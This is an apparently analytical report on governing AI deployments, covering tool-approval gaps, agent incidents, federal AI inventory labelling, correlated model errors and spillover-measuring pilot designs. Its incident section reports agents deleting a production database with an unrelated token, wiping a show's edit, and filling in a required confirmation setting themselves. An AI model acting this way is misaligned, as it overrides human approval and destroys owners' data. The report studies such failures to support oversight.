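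An approval step may also be missing. Under MCP, either the tool or the application running the agent can ask the user to confirm an action. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 90% of destructive tools, such as those that delete data or move money, do not ask for confirmation themselves. Of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits, 32 had no approval step by default. When the researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications among the 41, nothing enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. Including seven closed-source applications reduced this to 47.5%.

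Tools can run without the user's approval partly because tool developers and application developers each expect the other to ask for it. Some tool developers state that they rely on the application to ask, while developer kits leave the choice to whoever builds the application. Some tools do request approval, but run anyway if the application cannot pass the request to the user. These are default settings, so an organisation can often turn approval on, but a reviewer has to confirm that someone did.

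The confirmation also has to come from a person. Yao and colleagues asked agents to delete a note using a tool that required a confirmation setting. In five of the programs they tested, the model filled in the setting itself.

If applications asked for approval unless a tool was labeled harmless, the share of pairs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also have to give approval in 82.6% of the pairs involving harmless tools, up from 32.5%. McKerchar warns that people approve without thinking when software asks too often, and recommends saving human approval for rare and irreversible actions. OpenAI adds that the approver should see the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination, since the name of a familiar service provides little information.

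### Agents that went beyond their task

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had trouble with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database in nine seconds.

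Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could delete data. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Its infrastructure provider, Railway, then recovered the rest from separate disaster backups. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane made contact, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

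The two companies disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway has since changed its system so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token gave far more access than its purpose required. A trace that recorded only the token's purpose would have listed "web domains" and missed the database.

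Crane also published the agent's written account of the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, and Cuneo and colleagues advise keeping such accounts separate from the system's record of what happened.

Some owners may not recover data that an agent deletes. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

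Amazon disputes that AI was to blame for a December 2025 interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows cloud customers what they are spending. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that the interruption lasted 13 hours, after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says any developer tool could have caused it. It also says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that it received no customer inquiries. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

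Even if Amazon is right about the cause, the case shows that a unit needs to trace an agent's permissions. An agent that inherits an engineer's access can reach whatever the engineer can, including a service that outside customers use. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which adds an independent decision before an agent or an engineer can affect customers.

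The evidence for the last case is weaker, because the company is unnamed and the account is several steps removed from it. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant about a financial services provider. The provider's agent reconciled errors in an accounting ledger and could read and change the internal billing databases. It repeatedly tried to correct a corrupted entry, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The attempts cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

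An hourly spending limit would have stopped the agent, but a per-action limit would not, because each call cost only a little over $3.

### Levels of autonomy

Some organisations might prefer a simpler rule than a full trace, such as letting units approve any agent below a certain level of autonomy. Cuneo and colleagues propose five levels, which the table applies to the hearing-aid company.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example |
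|---|---|---|
| **0: Assist** | Find and summarise information | Summarise a customer's case |
| **1: Recommend** | Recommend an action that a person decides on and carries out | Draft a reply for an employee to send |
| **2: Act with approval** | Carry out each consequential action after a person approves it | Send a reply once an employee approves it |
| **3: Bounded autonomous** | Carry out a defined class of actions without individual approval | Refund up to $150 |
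| **4: High-authority autonomous** | Coordinate broader tasks under supervision | Run refunds, repairs and replacements together |

The levels show when a person has to decide, but level 2 does not specify which person. A support employee could approve a refund from another department's budget. Cuneo and colleagues also caution that a level does not measure risk. The agent's permissions are in a separate document, the *operating envelope*, which lists the accounts, data, tools and limits that apply.

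Singapore's IMDA framework comes closer to tracing an agent's effects, because its risk factors include write access and reversibility. These factors help a reviewer work out what the agent could do to another department's system, while the autonomy levels help show when a person would intervene. A reviewer using either scheme would still have to identify who owns the affected systems.

Autonomy level alone would be a poor basis for local approval. If units could approve everything up to level 1, the support team could give its read-only agent access to all 40,000 customer records without asking audiology. The same rule would require higher review for an agent that moves the team's own closed cases into an archive folder by itself.

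## Why are spillovers underestimated?

Suppose the emergency department writes on the screening form for its bed model that the model will affect nobody else, when it will make patients on the surgical ward wait longer. Four things could explain the wrong answer. The department may want the model enough to understate its effects. The form may define an effect so narrowly that "nobody" is technically correct. The department may not see what happens on the surgical ward. Or the delay may be too small to mention, and matter only because five other departments have bought similar tools.

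These causes need different remedies. An independent reviewer would not want the model as the department does, but would still have to write "nobody" if the form's definition required it. A broader definition would not help a department that knows nothing about other wards. Even perfect answers about one tool would not show the combined effects of six tools.

### Agencies that label their own AI

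US federal agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI uses and classify the entries themselves. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* tells each agency to state whether each use is high-impact, meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The label brings extra work, so agencies have a reason to avoid it.

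A project can be high-impact without having spillovers. A tool that helps decide pension claims, for example, may be high-impact even if it affects only people the agency is responsible for. The inventory therefore shows how organisations classify their own projects, but not how many spillovers they missed.

The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, of which agencies labelled 445 high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies listed another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Even if all 110 determinations were wrong, the high-impact share would rise only from 12% to 15%. A larger undercount would have to include some of the 3,056 entries with neither label.

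Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 federal inventories. The 2025 label "high-impact" is equivalent to the 2024 labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Of the uses that had one of the 2024 labels, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Only eight uses without a 2024 label were labeled high-impact in 2025. The 32 that lost their label included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, among them tools that sort threats reported to FBI field offices.

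Agencies removed more high-impact labels around 3 April 2026, the deadline to apply the required safeguards to high-impact uses or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes several changes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relabelled a records management system as not high-impact in a revised inventory. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) dates one of the revised files 7 April. The Department of Energy removed the label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Department of Veterans Affairs kept the label on four deployed uses but moved them back to pre-deployment or retired them, which also exempted them from the safeguards.

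The timing suggests that some agencies were avoiding work. But the deadline may also have led officials to read the definition carefully, perhaps for the first time, and a general office assistant like Copilot may never have qualified as high-impact. The label didn't always create much work, either. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required safeguard information.

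The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the risk information it had already entered. The department explained its downgrade of a visa database with facial recognition by describing the database as an advanced search function. It also upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the decision needing the most explanation "is the one that comes with the least".

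### Differences between agencies

Veterans Affairs labelled 59% of its AI uses high-impact, the Justice Department 36% and Homeland Security 23%. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) labelled two of its 447, although Brookings counted 89 HHS uses that support health and medical services. NASA labelled one of 425.

The variation is partly due to the different work agencies do. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while HHS spends much of its effort on research, regulation and grants. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI was still in research or discovery, partly because of strict safety standards for human spaceflight. It initially identified three uses as potentially high-impact but decided after assessing them that they did not qualify. NASA's focus on research explains its own share of high-impact uses better than it explains the government-wide share, which would rise only from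 12.3% to 13.9% if NASA were left out.

Agencies also use different procedures. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* describes a working group at the Energy Department that wrote a checklist for high-impact uses. It also describes a Transportation Department committee that advises the department's chief AI officer on each use's potential effects. Two agencies with identical tools could therefore label them differently, even if neither is trying to evade review.

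The counts cannot show which labels are wrong. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* acknowledges that it is unclear whether HHS misclassified anything. The closest thing to a demonstrated error involves PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Brookings found that two Justice Department offices had listed what appeared to be the same use of PATTERN, one as high-impact and the other as not. If the uses are the same, one label must be wrong.

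An independent re-rating would provide stronger evidence. Suppose two outside reviewers took a random sample of 100 entries with neither label, investigated how each agency used the tool, and concluded that three were high-impact. At that rate, about 90 of the 3,056 entries with neither label would be wrong, though a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error. The reviewers would need more than the inventory's short descriptions, since an agency may have left out an important effect.

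### Self-ratings compared with independent ratings

Research ethics allows a direct comparison between the judgments of proposers and independent reviewers. At US universities, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects, but some low-risk studies are exempt from full review. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* describes a pilot in which researchers at ten universities used an online questionnaire, or "wizard", to determine whether their own studies were exempt. Each university's IRB independently reviewed the same studies.

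The wizard and the IRB agreed on 81% of the 264 studies with a completed questionnaire, leaving about 50 disagreements. In at least ten of these, the university had applied stricter criteria than the regulations required. In up to 23, the researcher had misunderstood the exemption categories. Counting both groups as agreements would raise the rate to about 94%. But such misunderstandings make self-rating unreliable. If they still count as disagreements, the rate is about 85%.

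Not all the errors favoured the researchers. In the ten stricter decisions, the universities arguably overestimated the risk. However, the wizard did not screen adequately for sensitive information, such as drug use or criminal activity, in studies that could identify participants. The published summary does not break down the other disagreements by direction.

The 81% may also overstate how well self-rating works in general. The wizard flagged roughly 30% of the pilot's 542 studies for concerns such as vulnerable participants or instructors studying their own students, and another 120 because the answers suggested that researchers struggled with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects". The designers later moved the questions that rule out self-review to the start, so a researcher with an unsuitable study could find out in under four minutes. An AI screening form could likewise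 start with questions about shared resources and other owners' systems, and refer difficult cases before the proposer has to judge them.

Classifying AI seems to be harder. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people working in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, to place systems in the risk classes of the draft AI Act. The researchers measured accuracy only on four "obvious" systems that the draft mentioned. Participants gave 21 correct answers out of 32 (65.6%) when they worked from the draft's text and 23 out of 32 (71.9%) when they used a decision tree.

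These participants had no stake in the systems, so self-interest cannot explain their mistakes. They underrated some systems and overrated others. Nearly half of those who used the tree classed a system that recognises patients' emotions as limited-risk, when the correct class was high-risk. Some participants with legal training classed software that estimates whether someone will reoffend as prohibited, while the researchers classed it as high-risk. Several with expertise in ethics tended to call every system prohibited.

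Participants also disagreed with one another. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Even with the tree, alpha reached only 0.44 for the obvious systems, and it fell from 0.23 to 0.09 for four harder ones. An independent reviewer could therefore still misread the categories, even without the proposer's motive to underrate a project.

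*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 employees of a large industrial company who used an online tool to classify AI systems under the final Act. The study does not report how many classifications were correct, but it identifies why people went wrong. Many struggled to decide whether a system was a "safety component". Some considered how a system might be misused when the question was about its intended use, which would tend to make the risk look higher. In the second phase, 21 of 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions, but only six clicked to see an expert's contact details.

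Some of this confusion comes from the law. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act leaves part of the risk assessment to the system's provider or deployer, but that neither its original impact assessment nor later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk. A hospital can avoid this problem by asking questions with checkable answers, such as how many beds are free at the busiest hour. It should not copy the Canadian rule that gives unknown answers the lowest score, because that rewards a proposer for not finding out.

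### When the narrow answer is correct

A department can answer every question honestly and still miss a spillover if the form's definitions leave it out. In more than half of the 32 federal downgrades, the agency explained that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The wording in the definition is "a principal basis", which is broader.

Two parts of Homeland Security treated the "principal basis" wording in opposite ways. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when it judged that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled comparable uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel agency, OPM, also uses "principal basis" to explain how a hiring tool can fall outside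 the high-impact definition.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether an AI is part of the decision-making process. Her question would cover a bed ranking that the bed manager considers alongside reports from the wards. It would also cover many harmless tools, such as a search engine that an official consults before deciding, so reviewers would have more cases to examine.

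The wording cannot explain all the downgrades. FedScoop notes that the previous administration's definitions also depended on whether an AI was "a principal basis" for agency decisions. Some agencies must have changed how they applied the phrase, what their tools did, or how they described them.

Two entries in HHS's AI inventories show how much a tool's description matters. The department's refugee office receives hundreds of forms a day about the safety of children who have left its care, and it has too few staff to review them promptly. The 2024 inventory described an AI tool that would help with the backlog and recommend which forms to prioritise, and HHS gave it one of the stricter labels. A very similar entry in 2025, under a different title, describes a tool that extracts information and checks whether forms are complete, but it doesn't mention prioritising them. HHS determined that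 this tool was not high-impact because it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points".

Removing the priority recommendation may have made the tool less risky, but if staff sort the forms by the extracted information, an extraction error could still leave an urgent report waiting behind less serious ones. To judge the effect on the queue, a reviewer would need to know how staff use the output, which a description of the software alone would not include.

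Reporting rules can also hide spillovers. OMB lets agencies list 20 common kinds of AI use collectively, without a separate entry for each, unless the use is high-impact. One of the 20 is prioritising help desk tickets, a routine-sounding task that can affect every office sharing the help desk. If software moves one office's requests forward, people in other offices wait longer to have their computers fixed.

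### Costs outside the proposer's view

A proposer usually sees a project's benefits more clearly than its harm to others. The emergency department wants the bed model to shorten its own patients' waits, so it already tracks those waits, but it would have to ask another department for the surgical figures.

OMB's inventory form has the same imbalance. In its general section, agencies describe the problem the AI should solve and the benefits they expect. They have to describe its potential impacts, and how they identified them, only in the section for deployed high-impact uses. At least 3,166 of the 3,611 entries (88%) therefore did not have to include this information. Officials may have considered these impacts without recording them, so the form is only indirect evidence of neglect. But it gives officials little reason to look for them, and readers can't tell from it whether they did.

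Family doctors would have to do most of the follow-up that reviewers recommended in the LungIMPACT trial, so a radiology department that measured only its own reporting times would miss all of that work.

Environmental assessors face a similar problem when they predict a project's effects, and a few researchers have checked their predictions. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from the environmental statements of 28 UK projects but could audit only 488. Of these, 383 (79%) were accurate or nearly accurate and 105 (21%) were inaccurate. They therefore confirmed only 44% of the 865 predictions as accurate or nearly accurate.

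The direction of these errors varies. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from a professional institute in Australia and New Zealand, reports that both overprediction and underprediction are common in the few available studies. In the United States, AASHTO's *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a research proposal from an association of state transportation officials, says there is little or no information on how accurate such predictions are. These audits therefore do not support a general claim that assessors underestimate harm.

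EIANZ also reports that assessors rarely miss an impact entirely. This is some evidence that proposers don't overlook effects, but it may not apply to AI. An environmental assessment can involve site surveys, specialists and comments from neighbours, while a department head might complete an AI form in 20 minutes. The department head is more likely to forget an effect, and there would then be no prediction about it to check later.

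Vague predictions are almost as hard to check. EIANZ warns that assessments often contain ambiguous or unverifiable statements, and that practitioners may hide uncertainty to appear confident. "Minimal impact on other wards" could describe almost any result. The bed manager could check a prediction that surgical patients will wait no more than five minutes longer on average. But the unit's pilot may not test that prediction if the unit again collects data only on its own patients.

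Overestimating the benefits can lead to the same bad decision as underestimating the harm. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the predicted and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia, and its title indicates that the predictions were too optimistic. It notes that decision-makers often approve such projects because they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm. Suppose a hospital department expects a tool to save it 80 hours a week and correctly predicts that other departments will lose 60. The hospital would approve the tool for a net gain of 20 hours. If the tool saves only 50 hours, the hospital loses 10 hours a week, even though the department reported the spillover accurately.

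### Small effects that add up

Reviewers who assess each deployment separately can underestimate the combined effect, even if they judge every deployment correctly and nobody has split a project to avoid review. Suppose 20 hospital departments each use AI to complete forms for the central records office, and the office spends an average of five hours a week correcting each department's mistakes. Five hours may be too little to justify higher-level review, but the 20 departments together create 100 hours of work a week.

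The office also needs to know how much the total varies from week to week. Let *n* be the number of departments, *s*² the variance of the weekly loss that each one causes, and *r* the correlation between the losses from any two departments. An *r* of 1 means that all the losses rise and fall together, while an *r* of 0 means that a large loss from one department doesn't help predict the losses from the others.

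The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. There are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², so the total variance is *ns*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With 20 departments and a standard deviation of one hour each, the total is:

- 20 × 1 = 20 when *r* = 0, giving a standard deviation of about 4.5 hours
- 20 × 10.5 = 210 when *r* = 0.5, giving a standard deviation of about 14.5 hours

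Suppose the records office has 110 hours a week for corrections, and the weekly workload follows a normal distribution with an average of 100 hours. The office would run out of time in about one week in 80 with no correlation, and in about one week in four with a correlation of 0.5.

No department could discover this from its own records. Each would see that it causes about five hours of corrections a week, give or take an hour, whether the correlation is zero or 0.5. Only someone who sees all the losses together, such as the records office, can tell which correlation is the true one.

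Combining departments' losses can make the total relatively more predictable than any single department's loss, because high and low weeks partly cancel out when errors are independent. The standard deviation is 20% of the average loss for one department but only 4.5% of the average total for all 20. If the departments' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 14.5% of the average total.

### Shared models and vendors

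Departments that buy separately can still end up with the same underlying model. The federal inventory lists 102 uses of some version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 of Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. An agency might reasonably have considered losing one such tool a minor inconvenience, but the order applied to every agency's uses at once. A faulty update or an outage could also disrupt all those uses at the same time.

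Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated when models shared a developer or base architecture, and when the individual models were more accurate.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a higher average correlation of 0.77, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. GPT-4o is now old, but newer models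 may not be more independent if more accurate models make more correlated errors.

The table applies these correlations to the records office.

| Correlation between departments' losses | Standard deviation of the weekly total | Weeks in which the office runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| **0** (independent errors) | 4.5 hours | 1% |
| **0.26** (different model families) | 10.9 hours | 18% |
| **0.36** (same model family) | 12.5 hours | 21% |
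| **0.5** (illustration) | 14.5 hours | 25% |
| **0.77** (forecasting models) | 17.7 hours | 29% |

Even a modest correlation makes a large difference when there are 20 departments. Switching some of them to a different family of models would help only slightly. These figures are illustrative, because the studies gave every model the same questions, whereas departments process different forms. That difference could reduce the correlation between their losses, though a shared outage could greatly increase it.

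Correlated errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The panel provided about as much independent information as 2.18 models, in line with the variance formula, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

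Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not always select it.

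Choosing more accurate models can reduce shared errors more than choosing models from different families. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *r*, they both accept the same false claim with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 20% and *r* = 0.36, that is 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one model with an equally accurate one from another family reduces this to 8.2% if *r* falls to 0.26. Halving both models' error rates instead reduces it to 4.2% if *r* stays at 0.36, or to 6.4% if *r* rises to 0.6. Gorbett and colleagues measured an even smaller benefit from mixing families. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second type of probe, mixing families slightly increased shared acceptance.

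US bank regulators already recommend assessing the risk of models together as well as individually. A hospital could do this by recording the underlying model and supplier of every AI tool, including those that departments approve themselves. The records office could also log the hours it spends correcting each department's forms. After a few months, it could estimate how strongly those hours are correlated across departments and decide how much spare time to keep for bad weeks.

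## Can a pilot detect effects outside the unit that runs it?

The records office's log shows how many hours it spends on corrections, but not how many it would have spent if no department used AI. Organisations usually estimate what a tool changes by running a pilot, a limited trial in which some people or departments use the tool and others don't. A pilot can detect effects outside the unit that runs it, but only if somebody plans to measure them. The usual comparison of users with non-users can give a badly wrong estimate when the tool affects both groups.

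### Two clinics and one waiting list

Suppose clinics A and B take patients from the same waiting list, and each fills 50 appointments a week. Clinic A starts using an AI tool that contacts patients when they are most likely to answer, and now fills 60. The list supplies only 100 patients a week, so clinic B fills 40. An analyst who compares the clinics finds a gain of 20 appointments, and a manager who compares A with its own past finds a gain of 10. But the clinics still see 100 patients between them, so the total gain is zero.

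Statisticians call this problem *interference*, meaning that one group's treatment changes another group's outcome. An ordinary comparison uses the untreated group to estimate what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. Clinic B's 40 appointments give a poor estimate, because A would have filled 50 without the tool. Interference can also hide a benefit. If the list had enough patients for both clinics and A's reminders helped B too, A might fill 60 appointments and B 55. The comparison would then show a gain of 5, although the two clinics together had gained 15.

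Statisticians separate these effects using *potential outcomes*, the results that the same unit would have under different arrangements. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, write a potential outcome as *y*(*P*, *T*). Here, *y* is the number of appointments a clinic fills each week. *P* is 1 if any clinic on the shared list uses the tool and 0 if none does, while *T* is 1 if this particular clinic uses it and 0 if not. If the two clinics are alike, *y*(0, 0) = 50, *y*(1, 1) = 60 and *y*(1, 0) = 40. This gives three effects:

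- The *direct effect* is *y*(1, 1) − *y*(1, 0) = 20, the difference between having the tool and not having it when one clinic on the list uses it.
- The *spillover effect* is *y*(1, 0) − *y*(0, 0) = −10, the change for a clinic without the tool when the other clinic adopts it.
- The *total effect* is *y*(1, 1) − *y*(0, 0) = 10, the sum of the other two.

Despite its name, the total effect covers only the clinic that has the tool. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) also describes the *overall effect*, which compares the average for the whole group with the average if nobody had the treatment. This measure should matter most to the hospital, and for the two clinics it is (60 + 40)/2 − 50 = 0.

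*Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) points out that the overall effect of a treatment depends on who receives it. An estimate from a small pilot may therefore not apply to wider use. If Clinic B also bought the tool, Clinic A would lose its gain, and each clinic would go back to filling 50 appointments.

### Designs that can measure a spillover

Researchers have several ways to deal with interference, which differ in what they can estimate and how much data they need.

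| Design | What it identifies | Main assumptions | What limits its precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Randomise whole clusters** | The effect of everyone in a cluster having the tool, compared with nobody | Nothing passes between clusters | The number of clusters |
| **Vary the share treated** | Direct and spillover effects separately | Nothing passes between clusters, and only the share treated matters | The number of clusters at each share, including zero |
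| **Switch the tool on and off** | The effect of the whole system having the tool | Effects fade within a known time, and nobody acts in anticipation | The number of separately randomised periods |
| **Track units that share resources** | The spillover on those units | Without the tool, they would have changed as the comparison units did | The number of units and how much their outcomes vary |

A *cluster* is a set of units likely to affect one another, such as all the clinics on one waiting list. In a cluster trial, researchers randomly choose which clusters get the tool, and every unit in a chosen cluster uses it. Clinics A and B would fill 50 appointments each with or without the tool, so the estimated effect would correctly be zero.

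The drawback is that outcomes within a cluster tend to rise and fall together, like the correlated losses at the records office. By the same variance formula, in a trial of 40 hospitals with 10 clinics each and a correlation of 0.2 within hospitals, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be with independent clinics, so the 400 clinics provide about as much information as 143 independent ones. A single hospital may have only one cluster, and if so, it cannot run such a trial alone.

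In a *saturation design*, researchers first randomly assign each cluster a share of units to treat, such as none, half or all, and then randomly choose which units to treat. Comparing untreated units in the partly treated clusters with units in the untreated clusters gives the spillover. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) adds the assumption that a unit's outcome depends on how many others in its cluster receive the treatment, but not on which ones. That assumption would be doubtful if the units were clinics and one were ten times the size of the rest.

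A *switchback* turns the tool on and off for the whole system and compares the periods. One hospital can do this by itself, for example by using the bed model in randomly chosen weeks and measuring the wait for every patient, including those on the surgical ward.

The main difficulty is carryover from one period to the next. A patient who gets a bed on Sunday because of the model may still be in it on Wednesday, after the hospital has switched the model off. The LungIMPACT trial of X-ray triage may have had the same problem. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) shows that when carryover fades quickly, the error of a standard switchback shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/3), where *T* is the length of the experiment. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as long, instead of the four times it would take without carryover. Discarding the first part of each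 period, known as a burn-in, recovers most of the loss.

Switchbacks can also seem more precise than they are. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that they can produce many observations from relatively few independent assignments. Suppose a hospital runs a four-week pilot and randomly picks two weeks for the bed model. There are six possible pairs, so the model has a one in six chance of being assigned the two worst weeks for surgical patients, even if the hospital records thousands of waits. With eight weeks, four of them using the model, the chance of picking the worst four falls to one in 70. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises against switchbacks where carryover is large, switching is expensive or the system is changing rapidly.

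Tracking is the easiest option for a single department. Before the pilot starts, the department lists the units that share its beds, staff or equipment, and finds similar units that don't. Suppose surgical patients' average wait for a bed rises from 6 hours to 6.8 during the pilot, while at another hospital without the model it rises from 6 hours to 6.5. The estimated spillover is 18 minutes. The department should choose the units in advance because once it has seen the results, it could pick wards where waits didn't change.

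### Experiments that found displacement

Crépon and colleagues used a saturation design to study a French programme in which private agencies helped young graduates who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. They divided 235 local labour markets into five groups and offered help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the eligible job seekers. After eight months, they surveyed people about their jobs.

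Among people without a job at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who were not offered it. But the people not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than similar people in areas without the programme. The total effect was therefore about 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate of displacement is also uncertain, as it is significant only at the 10% level.

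Only some of those offered help enrolled. For every 1,000 who did, an ordinary comparison within the same areas would show 57 extra jobs. Comparing them with people in unaffected areas reduces this to 36. For every 1,000 participants, there were also about 2,300 people in the treated areas who did not receive help, and a loss of 2.1 points among them amounts to 48 jobs. On these figures, the job losses exceeded the gains, although the margin of error includes no net change. The gains to participants had disappeared after 12 months.

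Even with this large trial, Crépon and colleagues could not establish whether displacement grew with the share of eligible graduates offered help. These graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so offering help to 75% of them instead of 25% raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by just 9.5 points. The researchers also had no data on the ineligible people who might have lost jobs to participants.

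*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at Airbnb that measured how much interference distorts an ordinary comparison. The researchers grouped similar homes into clusters, using records of which homes people viewed in the same search. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomly set higher or lower booking fees for each home separately. In the rest, every home in a cluster got the same treatment. The experiment covered 4.6 million listings over six days in March 2019.

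Higher fees reduced bookings whether homes were randomised separately or in clusters, but the reduction looked larger when they were randomised separately. Guests could then avoid a higher fee by booking a similar home in the comparison group, which widened the gap in bookings between the groups. Holtz and colleagues attribute 33% of the estimate from separately randomised homes to this interference, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. The true figure may be higher, because some competing homes were in different clusters.

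A second Airbnb experiment tested a new algorithm for suggesting prices to hosts. The best estimate was that interference accounted for 54% of the apparent effect, but even with 4.6 million listings, the experiment was too small to rule out zero. Many hosts ignored the suggestions, which diluted the effect.

Displacement can be small, however. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, tested a machine-learning system that recommended jobs on Sweden's largest online job board. They randomised both the 1.9 million users and the 605,000 vacancies, and kept some labour markets out of the experiment. Users who saw recommendations had an employment rate 0.65% higher than those who didn't. Other users were 1.5% less likely to get a job at a vacancy the system could recommend than at one it couldn't, a sign of crowding. But in the preliminary results,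 crowding reduced the 2% gain in employment at recommended jobs by only about 0.05 percentage points. The recommendations had larger effects for less popular vacancies, where an extra applicant has fewer rivals to displace.

### Recent AI trials

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, looked for effects on people who did not receive the AI tool. In June 2025, a Chinese hospital gave some patients a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The researchers randomly assigned 117 doctors to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. They offered the chatbot for a random half of the exposed doctors' online bookings and to none of the unexposed doctors' patients. If doctors changed their habits after meeting patients who had used the chatbot, the exposed doctors' other patients would get different care from the unexposed doctors' patients.

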